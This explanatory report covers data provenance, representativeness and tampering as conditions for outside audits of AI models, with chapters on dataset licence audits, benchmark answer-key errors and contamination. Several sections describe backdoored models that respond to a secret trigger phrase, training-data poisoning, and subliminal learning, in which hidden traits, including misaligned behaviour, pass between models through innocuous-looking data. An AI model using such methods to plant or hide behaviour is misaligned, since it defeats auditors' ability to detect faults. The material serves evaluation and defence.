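# Data quality, provenance and bias as conditions for third-party evaluation of AI models

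## The three data conditions and why outside evaluation depends on them

In third-party evaluation, people outside the organization that trained an AI model (the developer) test the model or check the developer's claims about it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) makes the usual case for this, that outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest than a company's own staff and bring a wider range of expertise. The US advocacy group also warns that it remains very hard to build tests that measure what the assessor wants to measure. Data is part of the difficulty, because what a regulator or a customer can learn from a test result depends on where the data behind the model and the test came from, how much of it there was, and whether anyone interfered with it.

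### How developers train and test a model

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers usually set the weights in stages. In pretraining, a program has the model predict each next fragment of an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on smaller, curated material, such as example answers and people's ratings of the model's replies. Training data is everything the model learned from at either stage. Test data is the set of questions, cases or records that someone uses to measure the finished model.

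A hypothetical company post-trains a general language model on 200,000 old job applications and recruiters' decisions on them, then sells it to employers, who use it to choose candidates for interview. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, forbids employers there to use such a tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. Bias here means a systematic difference in a model's errors or decisions between groups. The auditor has to report, among other things, the share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group that the tool selects. The law, which Cen and Alur (2024) use as their case study in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, shows how much an audit can depend on its data.

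### Who the evaluators are and what they can see

Cen and Alur distinguish external auditors, whom the company hires, from third-party auditors, whom it does not, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. The term "outside evaluator" covers both. An outside evaluator who checks a model against a stated rule or claim is an auditor.

An evaluator outside the company is not necessarily independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) requires that evaluators can use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the infrastructure, including test datasets and model access. In an international test of AI agents in 2025, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and phishing and annotated test data in Kiswahili, but the published record shows no sign that they ran the models themselves.

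With black-box access, an evaluator can send inputs to a model and see only its outputs. With white-box access, the evaluator can also see the model's weights and internal activity. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car; white-box access is like being able to inspect every component as well. Neither necessarily includes the training data. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) puts training data in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, along with source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Most outside evaluators had only black-box access as of December 2025, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026).

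### From test results to untested inputs

Suppose the auditor runs 3,000 applications through the hiring model. The model recommends 41% of the men and 40% of the women, and its choices match those of a panel of experienced recruiters nine times in ten. Employers will use the model on next year's applications, which nobody has tested it on, so the auditor needs several assumptions about data to conclude that it will treat men and women alike and judge applicants well.

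The model's agreement with the panel is evidence of good judgement only if the panel's verdicts are sound and the model was not trained on them. If the training data contained the same applications and verdicts, a problem known as contamination, the model may be repeating memorised answers. Its score would then be weak evidence of how well it judges new applicants.

The near-equal selection rates need a different assumption, about who was in the sample. Cen and Alur write the requirement as a formula. Let f be the model, G₁ and G₂ two groups of applicants, and η the largest gap the rule tolerates. The model complies if

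|E[f(x) | G₁] − E[f(x) | G₂]| ≤ η

where E stands for an average over the applicants x whom the model will meet. The auditor does not know that population and has to assume something about it. The New York rules make this harder than it sounds. They call for historical data, meaning records from actual use of the tool, and allow constructed applications only where the historical records are too few. They also bar the auditor from inferring anyone's race or sex, so applicants who did not state theirs drop out of the comparison. An employer may even leave out whole periods, provided it discloses the choice. Small groups suffer most from such losses. If only 30 of the 3,000 applicants are Black women and the model recommends 12 of them, the measured rate is 40%, but the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 25% to 58%.

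Planted behaviour is harder still to detect. If the auditor drew the 3,000 applications at random from the real pool and none produced a serious error, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1 in 1,000 (three divided by the number of tests). But somebody may have planted a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, the model might recommend anyone whose application contains a certain odd phrase. Ordinary applicants never write the phrase, so the 1 in 1,000 figure is still correct for them, but it doesn't apply to someone who knows the phrase and can get through every time.

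Casper and colleagues state that, without additional assumptions, a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system. They add that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors and other failures that typical test sets miss.

### Reliable sources, enough data, no tampering

The assumptions amount to three conditions. First, the data must come from reliable sources. An evaluator can judge this only with some record of provenance, meaning where the data came from, who made it, and what they did to it before use. Second, there must be enough data to limit bias and to measure what bias remains. Third, the data must be free of tampering. Each condition applies to the training data, the test data, and whatever the developer gives the evaluator. The table gives one way each condition could fail for the hiring model.

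| | Unreliable source | Too little data | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Many of the recruiters' decisions carry the wrong label | Few applicants over 55 appear, so the model has little to learn from about them | Someone inserts applications that teach the model to reward a secret phrase |
| Test data | The panel's verdicts are careless | Thirty Black women stand in for all of them | Someone swaps the hard cases for easy ones |
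| Material from the developer | The data summary describes an older version of the model | The sample of training records covers one employer out of forty | The developer removes embarrassing records before sharing the rest |

Data can meet one condition without meeting the others. A model trained on a million genuine, unaltered records of prejudiced decisions would mainly learn to reproduce the prejudice more exactly. "Enough" data therefore has to be representative, meaning that its make-up closely matches that of the people the model will judge, and the recorded decisions have to be worth learning from.

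Casper and colleagues cite researchers who searched widely used training datasets and found hateful, sexual and child-abuse content that others had overlooked. They also consider access to the data especially important for investigating poisoning when the data comes from the open internet, where strangers can add or change content. In poisoning, someone deliberately adds or alters training data to change what a model does.

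### The case for testing behaviour alone

A sceptic could argue that evaluators should test a model's decisions and leave the data alone, because the decisions are what help or harm applicants. Google made a similar argument about source code in 2021, when it told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. Cen and Alur offer much better arguments, but they don't go as far as the sceptic does.

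Their main argument is that models trained on the same data can differ greatly in accuracy, fairness and robustness if their architecture, learning algorithm or training settings differ. For the same reason, developers can easily get round strict rules about what training data must look like. An auditor who read all 200,000 old applications still could not say how this particular hiring model treats women, but the model's outputs would be evidence of it.

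Black-box testing also has practical advantages. It exposes no trade secrets or personal records. The same test works on a competitor's model, or on next year's version with a new architecture, as long as the inputs and outputs keep the same form. An auditor can also test situations that have not yet arisen, before the tool is used on any applicant. To do this with human recruiters, an auditor would have to gather everyone involved and ask them to judge a stack of applications as they normally would, and they could pretend to be fair. Cen and Alur consider a model's answers faithful to its behaviour in practice. That holds only if the auditor queries the model that employers use, and they list guaranteeing this as an open problem.

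The sceptic is right about some questions. If the auditor sends pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, and the model keeps rejecting the women, no fact about the training data could overturn the finding. An audit under the New York law also concerns outcomes rather than how the developer produced them, and Cen and Alur doubt that such an audit needs more than black-box access once the auditor knows the distribution of applicants.

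That proviso matters because the distribution of applicants is a fact about data. An evaluator who tests only a model's behaviour can ignore the training data but still has to trust the test data.

A clean result is also much weaker evidence than a failure. The New York rules call for enough data for a "statistically significant" audit, but Cen and Alur point out that a significance test can only reject a starting assumption, never confirm it. If the auditor starts by assuming that the tool complies, a fair tool should not produce a significant result however much data the employer provides, and an employer with a biased tool does best by handing over as little as possible. If the auditor starts by assuming that the tool does not comply, the employer has a reason to provide data, because it needs enough evidence to reject that assumption.

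Behavioural testing leaves other questions open. Outputs alone may not show whether the model had seen the test, and ordinary inputs will not reveal a trigger that ordinary people never use. They also do not show why the model went wrong, whether the developer was careless, or whether it had the right to use the records. Identical data can produce different models, so examining training data cannot replace testing the model, but this is not a reason to avoid doing both. Cen and Alur themselves treat black-box access as the minimum an auditor needs, and also recommend audits of how companies acquire, clean and document their data.

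### What audit guidance asks about data

Official guidance has asked about data for some time. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) is part of an accountability report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Department of Commerce. It lists questions for an audit, beginning with whether the system is fit for its purpose and performs as claimed. On data, the auditor should ask whether the material used in design, development, training, testing and operation is

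- of adequate provenance and quality,
- of adequate relevance and breadth, and
- subject to adequate data governance standards.

The list also covers whether there was enough documentation for an evaluator to answer these questions, and whether the developer disclosed enough about its training data. The questions about provenance and quality correspond to the condition of reliable sources, and those about relevance and breadth correspond to having enough data of the right kind. No question addresses tampering directly, though good provenance records and governance would help guard against it. The larger weakness is that NTIA set no threshold for "adequate".

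Brundage and colleagues are more specific about access. They want auditors to verify the safety and security claims of companies whose general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the best, using non-public information, and they define four levels of assurance:

- At level 1, the auditor spends weeks to a few months on one system, mostly with black-box access, and receives the company's attestations about how it trained the model. The auditor takes these largely at face value and cannot detect intentional concealment.
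- Level 2 adds subsets of the training data and interviews with staff. The auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone.
- Level 3 opens the training data itself, with detailed logs and cryptographic evidence of what the company trained. Very sophisticated deception could still succeed.
- Level 4 adds tamper-evident logging and checks on the hardware, with the aim of catching a company that is determined to cheat.

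They recommend level 1 as the minimum for all such developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they judged level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible, so nobody could yet deliver the levels that open all of the training data. Cost is another obstacle. They loosely estimate that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Their proposal matters even to the seller of a hiring model, because they argue that an audit of a company building on someone else's frontier model is fully credible only if the underlying model has been audited too.

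In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) propose that outsiders interview the people who built and use a system and examine its data, models and results. They tried this on a document-tagging tool at a private firm and a housing-allocation tool at a public agency, and found problems specific to each. They do not claim to have shown that a better process causes better outcomes, so a clear account of how a developer gathered its data cannot replace testing the model.

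Binding rules and public pledges require less. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) observes that New York's hiring law appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. Fortune (2026) reported that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI says developers of models posing systemic risks should give external evaluators free access for testing, but access to a model does not itself provide access to its data. In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. According to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026), the pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish. None of the five dated commitments that the White House published mentions data, so each company and its auditor will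 presumably decide what the auditor may see.

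## Where training data comes from and how its origin is recorded

Even an auditor with full access to a company's training data rarely sees the original sources. Several organisations have usually copied, cut and rewritten the material before the developer trains on it, so the auditor has to judge its reliability from whatever records they kept.

### From a web page to a training run

Suppose a retired recruiter publishes an article in 2015 on how to judge job applications. The page shows her name, the date and a notice forbidding commercial use. She corrects a mistake in 2018, and a careers website later copies the article without crediting her.

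Large collections of web text usually start with Common Crawl, a non-profit that uses software to visit web pages and publishes copies of them in batches called dumps. To gather web pages for the open model described in *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, started with 104 dumps containing 252.6 billion documents. Each copy includes the web address and the time of the visit, but not who wrote the text or when, and three versions of the recruiter's article can appear as unrelated documents. Developers then extract the main text from each page. If her name and the notice were in the margin, they may be removed along with the menus and advertisements.

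Filtering comes next. *Mangosteen* (2025), which presents a collection of Thai text, sets out the usual order: identify each page's language, filter for quality, remove duplicates, then filter out unwanted content. The finished collection contains no record of the rejected pages. If few of the remaining pages are about older workers, a reader cannot tell whether people wrote little about them or a filter removed such pages.

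When the Allen Institute found several copies of a document, it kept the one that Common Crawl had visited last. If that were an exact copy on the careers website, the collection would record that site's address instead of the recruiter's. It would also no longer show how many sites had carried the text.

The developer then decides how much of each source to use. For Olmo 3, the institute mixed web pages, academic papers, code and other material into 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for the main stage of pretraining. It followed this with 100 billion tokens that included a lot of mathematics, code and question answering. Someone who had a list of the sources but not the proportions would not know how much each one mattered. The finished weights contain no index of the documents the model was trained on.

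Post-training adds people's judgements and, increasingly, text from other models. A company might pay workers to mark which of two answers about the recruiter's article is better and keep only the majority verdict, discarding the record of who voted, what instructions they had and how often they disagreed. The company might also have a language model turn the article into fifty questions and answers. A search for the recruiter's sentences would then find nothing, and it would be hard to tell her mistakes from the model's.

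Other developers then reuse the resulting datasets. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) started with 83 widely used post-training datasets and had language models read papers, web pages and blog posts to identify each dataset's sources. They repeated this for every source they found, and people checked the uncertain answers. This produced a family tree of 430 datasets with 971 links between them. One dataset, Caco-1.3M, contained 38% of the questions in a mathematics test called Omni-Math. The questions came from older datasets, and Caco-1.3M's builders had not added the test themselves. The method relies on documentation, so it misses undocumented borrowing, and there are probably more links than it found.

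### What an evaluator needs to know about a source

For an evaluator, a source is reliable if its history gives some idea of where it is likely to be wrong. The first things to check are its author and date. The hiring company's 200,000 old decisions are better evidence of good judgement if trained recruiters made them in 2024 than if one overworked manager made them in 2009.

Evaluators need to know how data was collected because the collection method determines who is missing from it. If employers supplying hiring records had deleted rejected applications after six months, the data would overstate how often recruiters accepted applicants, and reading the remaining files would not reveal this. Evaluators also need to know about later changes to the data. If a contractor filled in missing qualifications by guesswork, the guesses would look like facts about applicants.

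Data with a well-documented origin can still be false. A forum post by a known author on a known date can be nonsense, though it may still be a good example of how people write. Data of unknown origin isn't necessarily bad, but the evaluator has to check it another way, such as by asking experts to judge a sample of the records again.

### Datasheets, data cards, Croissant and bills of materials

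Researchers have proposed several standard ways to record this history. The best known is the datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues designed for a dataset's creator to fill in. Its questions cover motivation, composition, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. In 2022, researchers at Google proposed data cards, which summarize much the same information in a structured form for readers with different levels of expertise.

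Both cover one dataset at a time. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Data Provenance Initiative* that this becomes hard to manage when a model trains on hundreds of datasets. They built a tool that uses stored records of each dataset to generate a "data provenance card", a sort of bibliography.

The industry consortium MLCommons designed the Croissant format for software to read. A Croissant file lists a dataset's creators, licence and layout. It can also include a checksum for each file, which is a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them. *CroissantMiner* (2026) presents a way to extract and validate these entries automatically.

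*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI bill of materials as a structured inventory of everything that went into developing a model, such as datasets and software libraries. CycloneDX and SPDX, two standards for listing the parts of ordinary software, now have fields for AI, but few developers use them.

A reader of any of these documents can see which sections the creator left blank, follow the links, and compare the description with the data if the data is public. A matching checksum shows only that a file is the one the creator described, not that the description is true or that the developer trained on that file and nothing else. Vandendriessche and colleagues argue that because creators write model cards, the equivalent documents for models, by hand, the cards are only self-declared statements without cryptographic checks or outside oversight. Their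 remedy is a platform that runs the training and signs the record itself.

Many developers don't disclose what data they used to train their models. According to *When Models Meet Users* (2026), Pepe and colleagues examined 159,000 models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models and datasets, and found that only 14% disclosed their training datasets.

### What audits of public datasets have found

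The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, has tried to find out how much of this history survives. For its first audit, Mahari and colleagues chose 44 popular collections of post-training data for language models, containing 1,858 datasets. Annotators traced each dataset through papers, code repositories and hosting sites, looking for a licence its creators had attached to the data rather than to the accompanying code. They then compared their findings with the entries on three public sites.

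| | GitHub | Hugging Face | Papers with Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licence listed | 72% | 69% | 70% |
| Same category of licence as the annotators found | 43% | 35% | 54% |
| More permissive than the annotators found | 29% | 27% | 16% |

The annotators themselves could find no licence for about 31% of the datasets, so most of the blanks on the sites were avoidable.

The last row of the table combines different failings, which affect 505 datasets on Hugging Face. For 217, the site listed no licence, although the creators had restricted the data to non-commercial or academic use. Another 164 had a commercial label, but the annotators found no basis for it. Only 122, or 7% of all the datasets, had a commercial label that contradicted the creators' restrictions. Mahari and colleagues think that contributors often mistook the licence on the code for a licence on the data.

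Finding the original sources took even more work, because they were often lost after several rounds of repackaging. The volunteers read about 500 academic papers, but for 7% of the datasets they could establish only that the text came from undisclosed web pages.

To measure language coverage, Mahari and colleagues gave each country k a score:

S_k = Σ_l (p_kl × Σ_i w_li)

p_kl is the share of country k's people who speak language l, and w_li is 1 if dataset i contains language l and 0 if it doesn't. English-speaking and Western European countries scored best, while much of Asia, Africa and South America had little or no coverage.

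The score can make a country look better represented than it is. If 1,500 datasets contained English and 10 contained Swahili, a country where 20% of people speak English and 90% speak Swahili would score 0.2 × 1,500 + 0.9 × 10 = 309, with 300 of that coming from English. Even when datasets included poorer countries' languages, the text nearly always came from North American or European creators and websites.

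*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh et al., 2024) extended the work to 3,916 datasets and also examined the terms of the original sources, including those of AI companies whose models had generated some of the text. Measured by volume, 21% of the text had a licence that restricted commercial use, but 99.8% had such a restriction on at least one of its sources. For speech the shares were 26% and 78%, and for video 33% and 99%. A dataset's own licence is therefore a poor guide to the terms on which its contents were first available. One restricted source was enough to count towards the higher figures, so they do not show how much of the material was itself restricted.

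Longpre and colleagues used a Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated dataset creators were by country. The coefficient is 0 if every country contributes equally and 1 if a single country contributes everything. It was 0.92 for text, 0.86 for speech and 0.74 for video. Datasets created by North American and European organisations held 93% of the text, while those created by African and South American organisations held under 0.2%. The datasets covered more countries and languages than in 2013, but the distribution had become significantly more even on only one measure, the language families in text.

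A later audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), traced licences from datasets through models into finished software. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined permissive licences, which allow almost any use as long as the user keeps the licence text and the credit to the creator. It found that 96.5% of datasets labelled with such a licence lacked the licence text. Even among models trained on datasets with complete paperwork, only 28% kept the creator's notice.

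In *Don't Trust the Label*, the same team (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) then traced 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application, and report that 62.3% passed through at least one item with no declared licence. In chains where every item had a declared licence, permissive terms lasted from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, while each category of stricter terms did so less than 7% of the time.

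Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under a permissive software licence. Anthropic, one of the developers that trained on it, later paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

A licence is about the easiest fact to pass along with a dataset, because it is a short label and people have legal reasons to care about it. If licences are lost this often, details such as who labelled the records or when the crawler visited are probably lost at least as often. A missing licence doesn't make data inaccurate, and none of these researchers tested whether the data was accurate.

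All of these audits cover public datasets. The two by Jewitt's team also leave out every model whose developer does not declare its training data, and only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face have such a declaration. Companies that keep their data secret may have better or worse records than the audits found.

Good records, where they exist, help developers choose training data. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, used the Initiative's annotations to select datasets with open licences, public-domain sources and no model-generated text.

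### Which questions each level of disclosure can answer

The evaluator depends on what the developer discloses for anything that isn't public. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five levels of disclosure and identifies the minimum disclosure each purpose requires. These five levels are separate from the four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues define for whole audits.

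| Level | What the developer provides | Questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset description | Size, sources, processing, and whether the data includes personal, copyrighted or synthetic material | Does the developer report using personal data? What steps did it take to remove poor data or test questions? |
| 1b. Supply-chain description | How, when and from whom it obtained the data; consent, licences, suppliers and workers | Did it license the data? How did it treat the people who labelled it? |
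| 2a. Membership queries | A yes or no on whether a given item is in the data | Is this person's record, this book or this test question in there? |
| 2b. Partial access | Samples or subsets | How representative is the data, if the sample is random and large enough? |
| 2c. Full access | All the data from one or more stages of training, validation and testing | How representative is the data as a whole? |

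Suppose the hiring auditor wants to know what share of the 200,000 old applications came from people over 55. A description of the data could mention that the company collected the applications from forty employers, but the auditor can only determine the share from the records themselves. If the true share were 5%, the share in a random sample of 2,000 applications would normally be within one percentage point of that. The share in a sample the company picked by hand could be much further off.

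Even full access leaves some questions about the data's origin unanswered. It reveals everything a membership query could, but the applications themselves would not show whether the applicants had agreed to this use or what the company paid its labellers. Shen and colleagues also doubt that outsiders can verify a company's claims about such matters by querying the model, and expect regulators to depend on complaints from workers, suppliers and consumers.

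Verifying a developer's answer often requires more access than receiving it. A developer can state at level 1a that its sources are diverse, and a regulator could test this with membership queries, but checking the replies requires the training data itself. An evaluator given samples or a full dataset must still establish that the developer trained on that data and left nothing out. Omissions are much harder to rule out, because the evaluator may not know what to look for.

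The phrase "in the training data" is also vague. An inspector who searches for exact phrases will miss translations and paraphrases. Shen and colleagues add that models can reproduce a passage from fragments even when the training data contains none of its word sequences, so a model may be able to produce a text even when the truthful answer to a membership query is "no".

### Synthetic data and subliminal learning

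Synthetic data, or model-generated text, has at least two origins: the material in the prompt and the model that responded. Longpre and colleagues found that the amount of synthetic data in public post-training datasets grew from less than 0.1% of the amount of encyclopedia text in 2020 to 10% in 2024. Synthetic data can be cleaner than web text and contain fewer personal details. Inspectors can read it like any other text, but experiments since 2025 suggest that reading it is not enough to assess it.

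In that year Alex Cloud and colleagues described what they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. The experimenters instruct a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as cats, and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
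3. They train a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

A student model trained on numbers from a teacher model often names the teacher's favourite animal. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, compared with 9% before training. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues also saw misaligned behaviour pass from teacher to student in this way.

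Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it fragile. It was strongest when they used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the weights, and the add-on was just the right size. It vanished when they adjusted all the weights. In the wolf test, leaving out the standard opening instruction that the student had seen during training lowered the rate to 13%. Cloud and colleagues had found no transfer between models that started training from different random weights, and their mathematical explanation assumes a shared starting point. On that evidence, an evaluator might worry only when the teacher and student are closely related models.

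Tang, Anand and Paulo found otherwise in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). They varied the starting weights, the order and content of the pretraining data, and the model's size and architecture, and compared each student with control students that had learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers. They also found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model. The table gives some of their results for number lists. A run counts as a success if the student favoured the animal more than any control did.

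| Teacher and student | Runs that succeeded | Median gain in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between unrelated models therefore happens but is usually weak, and the medians leave out all the unsuccessful runs. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also reports much weaker transfer across models. Most of Tang and colleagues' detailed experiments used a model with only 160 million weights and harmless traits such as liking bears, so the results may not carry over to large commercial models. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports that larger amounts of a teacher's output can make its hidden traits easier for a student to pick up.

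Another experiment by Tang and colleagues helps to explain why inspection fails. They replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers, preserving only how often the teacher had used each number at the start of a list. This kept 40–92% of the transfer in one family of small models, but only 5–36% in another. Where the signal lies in these frequencies, an inspector could read every list and find nothing wrong. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) raises a related possibility, that a filter meant to remove a trait could pass it on through the examples it keeps.

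Knowing where the data came from helps an evaluator judge what a student model may have inherited from its teacher. If both came from the same base model, the evaluator has more reason to suspect inherited faults and can test the student for the teacher's known ones. The teacher's training data matters too. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similarly strong preferences passed them on to very different degrees, depending on how the teachers' training documents had expressed the preference.

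Knowing where data came from also makes it easier to inspect. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) studied text from which every explicit mention of a bias had been filtered out. They converted the text into numerical summaries of its meaning, subtracted those of clean text, and looked for the topic closest to the difference. They identified the hidden topic with a score of 0.83 when they knew which model had generated the text (the teacher) and 0.46 when they didn't, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

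Creators of synthetic datasets often fail to record which version of a model generated the data. In Longpre and colleagues' audit, the generator listed most often was ChatGPT, with no version given.

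## Errors in test questions and overlap with training data

Evaluators often compare models on benchmarks, which are shared sets of questions with an answer key. People assemble benchmarks from exams, textbooks, websites and older benchmarks, and sometimes copy or introduce wrong answers. If the questions are public, they can also end up in a model's training data. Either problem can change a model's score without any change in what the model can do.

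### How wrong answer keys distort scores

Suppose the key is wrong for a share e of the questions. A model that answers everything correctly then scores 1 − e, so if e is 6%, a perfect model gets 94%. The only way to score higher is to give the same wrong answers as the key. In general,

observed score = (1 − e)·a + e·w

where a is the model's accuracy on the sound questions and w is how often it agrees with the key on the faulty ones.

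In a hypothetical test where 6% of the answer keys are wrong, model A gets 96% of the sound questions right and never matches a wrong key. It scores 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.902. Model B gets only 93% of the sound questions right but matches 60% of the wrong keys, perhaps because it was trained on the same faulty textbook that the question writers used. It scores 0.94 × 0.93 + 0.06 × 0.60 = 0.910 and ranks first, although it is the worse model.

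In this example, wrong answer keys can shift the gap between two models by at most 6 points. That would not matter if one model got 90% right and the other 60%, but the best models often differ by only a point or two.

### Early audits

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten widely used sets of images, text and audio and found evidence that label errors were common. The researchers used software to flag items whose label conflicted with a trained model's predictions. Five paid online workers then judged each flagged item, or a sample of the flagged items in the two largest sets. The researchers counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

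They found errors in at least 3.3% of items on average. The true rate was higher, because the workers saw only flagged items. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs, the first count was 6%. Experts then found problems with 16% of a sample of the unflagged images, which raised the estimate to close to 20%.

Correcting the labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but it greatly changed their ranking on the mislabelled images alone. On those images, NASNet, a large model, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. The larger models had reproduced more of the labellers' systematic mistakes, which corresponds to a high w in the formula above.

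*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) examines errors in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice benchmark for language models. Fourteen experts checked 100 random questions in each of its 57 subjects. The paper estimates that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. In virology the rate was 57%, probably because software had garbled questions taken from a textbook. Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th on the full virology sample but tied for first when the faulty questions were excluded.

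### Audits of current benchmarks

Newer and harder benchmarks have, if anything, had more errors. Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts review every question and answer, with AI models attempting each question as a cross-check. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Eight leading models scored 7–10 percentage points higher on the new version, and 30–40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong.

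The unsettled questions include some that need a specialist the team did not have, so the 73% figure does not mean that 73% of the original answers were wrong. The team works for Alibaba, which develops models. The team also used models' answers as evidence about which questions to correct, which may have favoured the answers models tend to give.

Coding benchmarks usually grade answers with automatic tests instead of an answer key. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix a problem in a real open-source program, and hidden tests check the fix. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500 that were judged sound. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined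 each task and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was that the tests required a detail, such as a particular function name, that the task never mentioned.

OpenAI picked tasks that a model had struggled with, so 59.4% is not the error rate for the whole benchmark. The 82 tasks found to have errors still make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

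OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that software flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%).

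Some of these faults raise scores. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the reviewers' main complaint was that the tests were lax enough to accept an incomplete fix. A model that failed all the other broken tasks could score at most about 75%, yet the best pass rate had reached 80.3%. Models must therefore be passing some tasks whose requirements the reviewers considered unfair, either by guessing the requirements or by having seen them.

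Grading software can misread answers even when the answer key is correct. In a review described in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), OpenAI's o1 model and then people checked the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. About 30 were invalid as graded. About 28 of those had grading faults, and only about one had a wrong key.

### Using models to find wrong keys

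Few auditors can afford to have experts redo every question, so they look for suspicious ones first. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, did this with the answers of 114 models to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. They used a formula from the design of human exams:

P = g + (h − g)·σ(k(θ − b))

P is the probability that a model of ability θ gives the answer in the key. The question has difficulty b, and k measures how sharply it separates weaker from stronger models. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so P moves from g for very weak models to h for very strong ones.

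Land and Bikel fitted the formula to each question twice, once with h fixed at 1 and once with h fixed at 0. For a sound question, h = 1 fits better because stronger models match the answer key more often. If h = 0 fits better, stronger models match the key less often, and the key is probably wrong. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had a wrong key. Newer benchmarks had copied some of the errors from older ones, including GSM8K.

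AI judges often disagree about which test items are wrong. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) reports an audit of the test portion of HH-RLHF, a dataset of people's preferences between pairs of replies. The researchers flagged 450 of its 8,552 pairs. One AI judge confirmed 191 errors, but at least two of three AI judges agreed on only 118, and all three agreed on 38.

Models can also agree on a wrong answer. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports a check of about 1,000 of the cybersecurity questions on which at least half the models chose the same answer and the key gave another. The key was wrong in 23.8% of cases and right in 65.4%. Such a disagreement is a good reason to recheck a question, but replacing the key with the models' shared answer every time would have introduced more errors than it removed.

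### How contamination raises a score

Contamination can make a weaker model look better even if every key is correct. Let c be the share of test questions that the model saw in training, a its accuracy on unseen questions and m its accuracy on seen ones. Then

observed score = (1 − c)·a + c·m

If a model saw 20% of a test's questions in training, and answers 95% of those and 60% of the rest correctly, it will score 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 67%. It would beat an uncontaminated model that answers 65% of the questions correctly.

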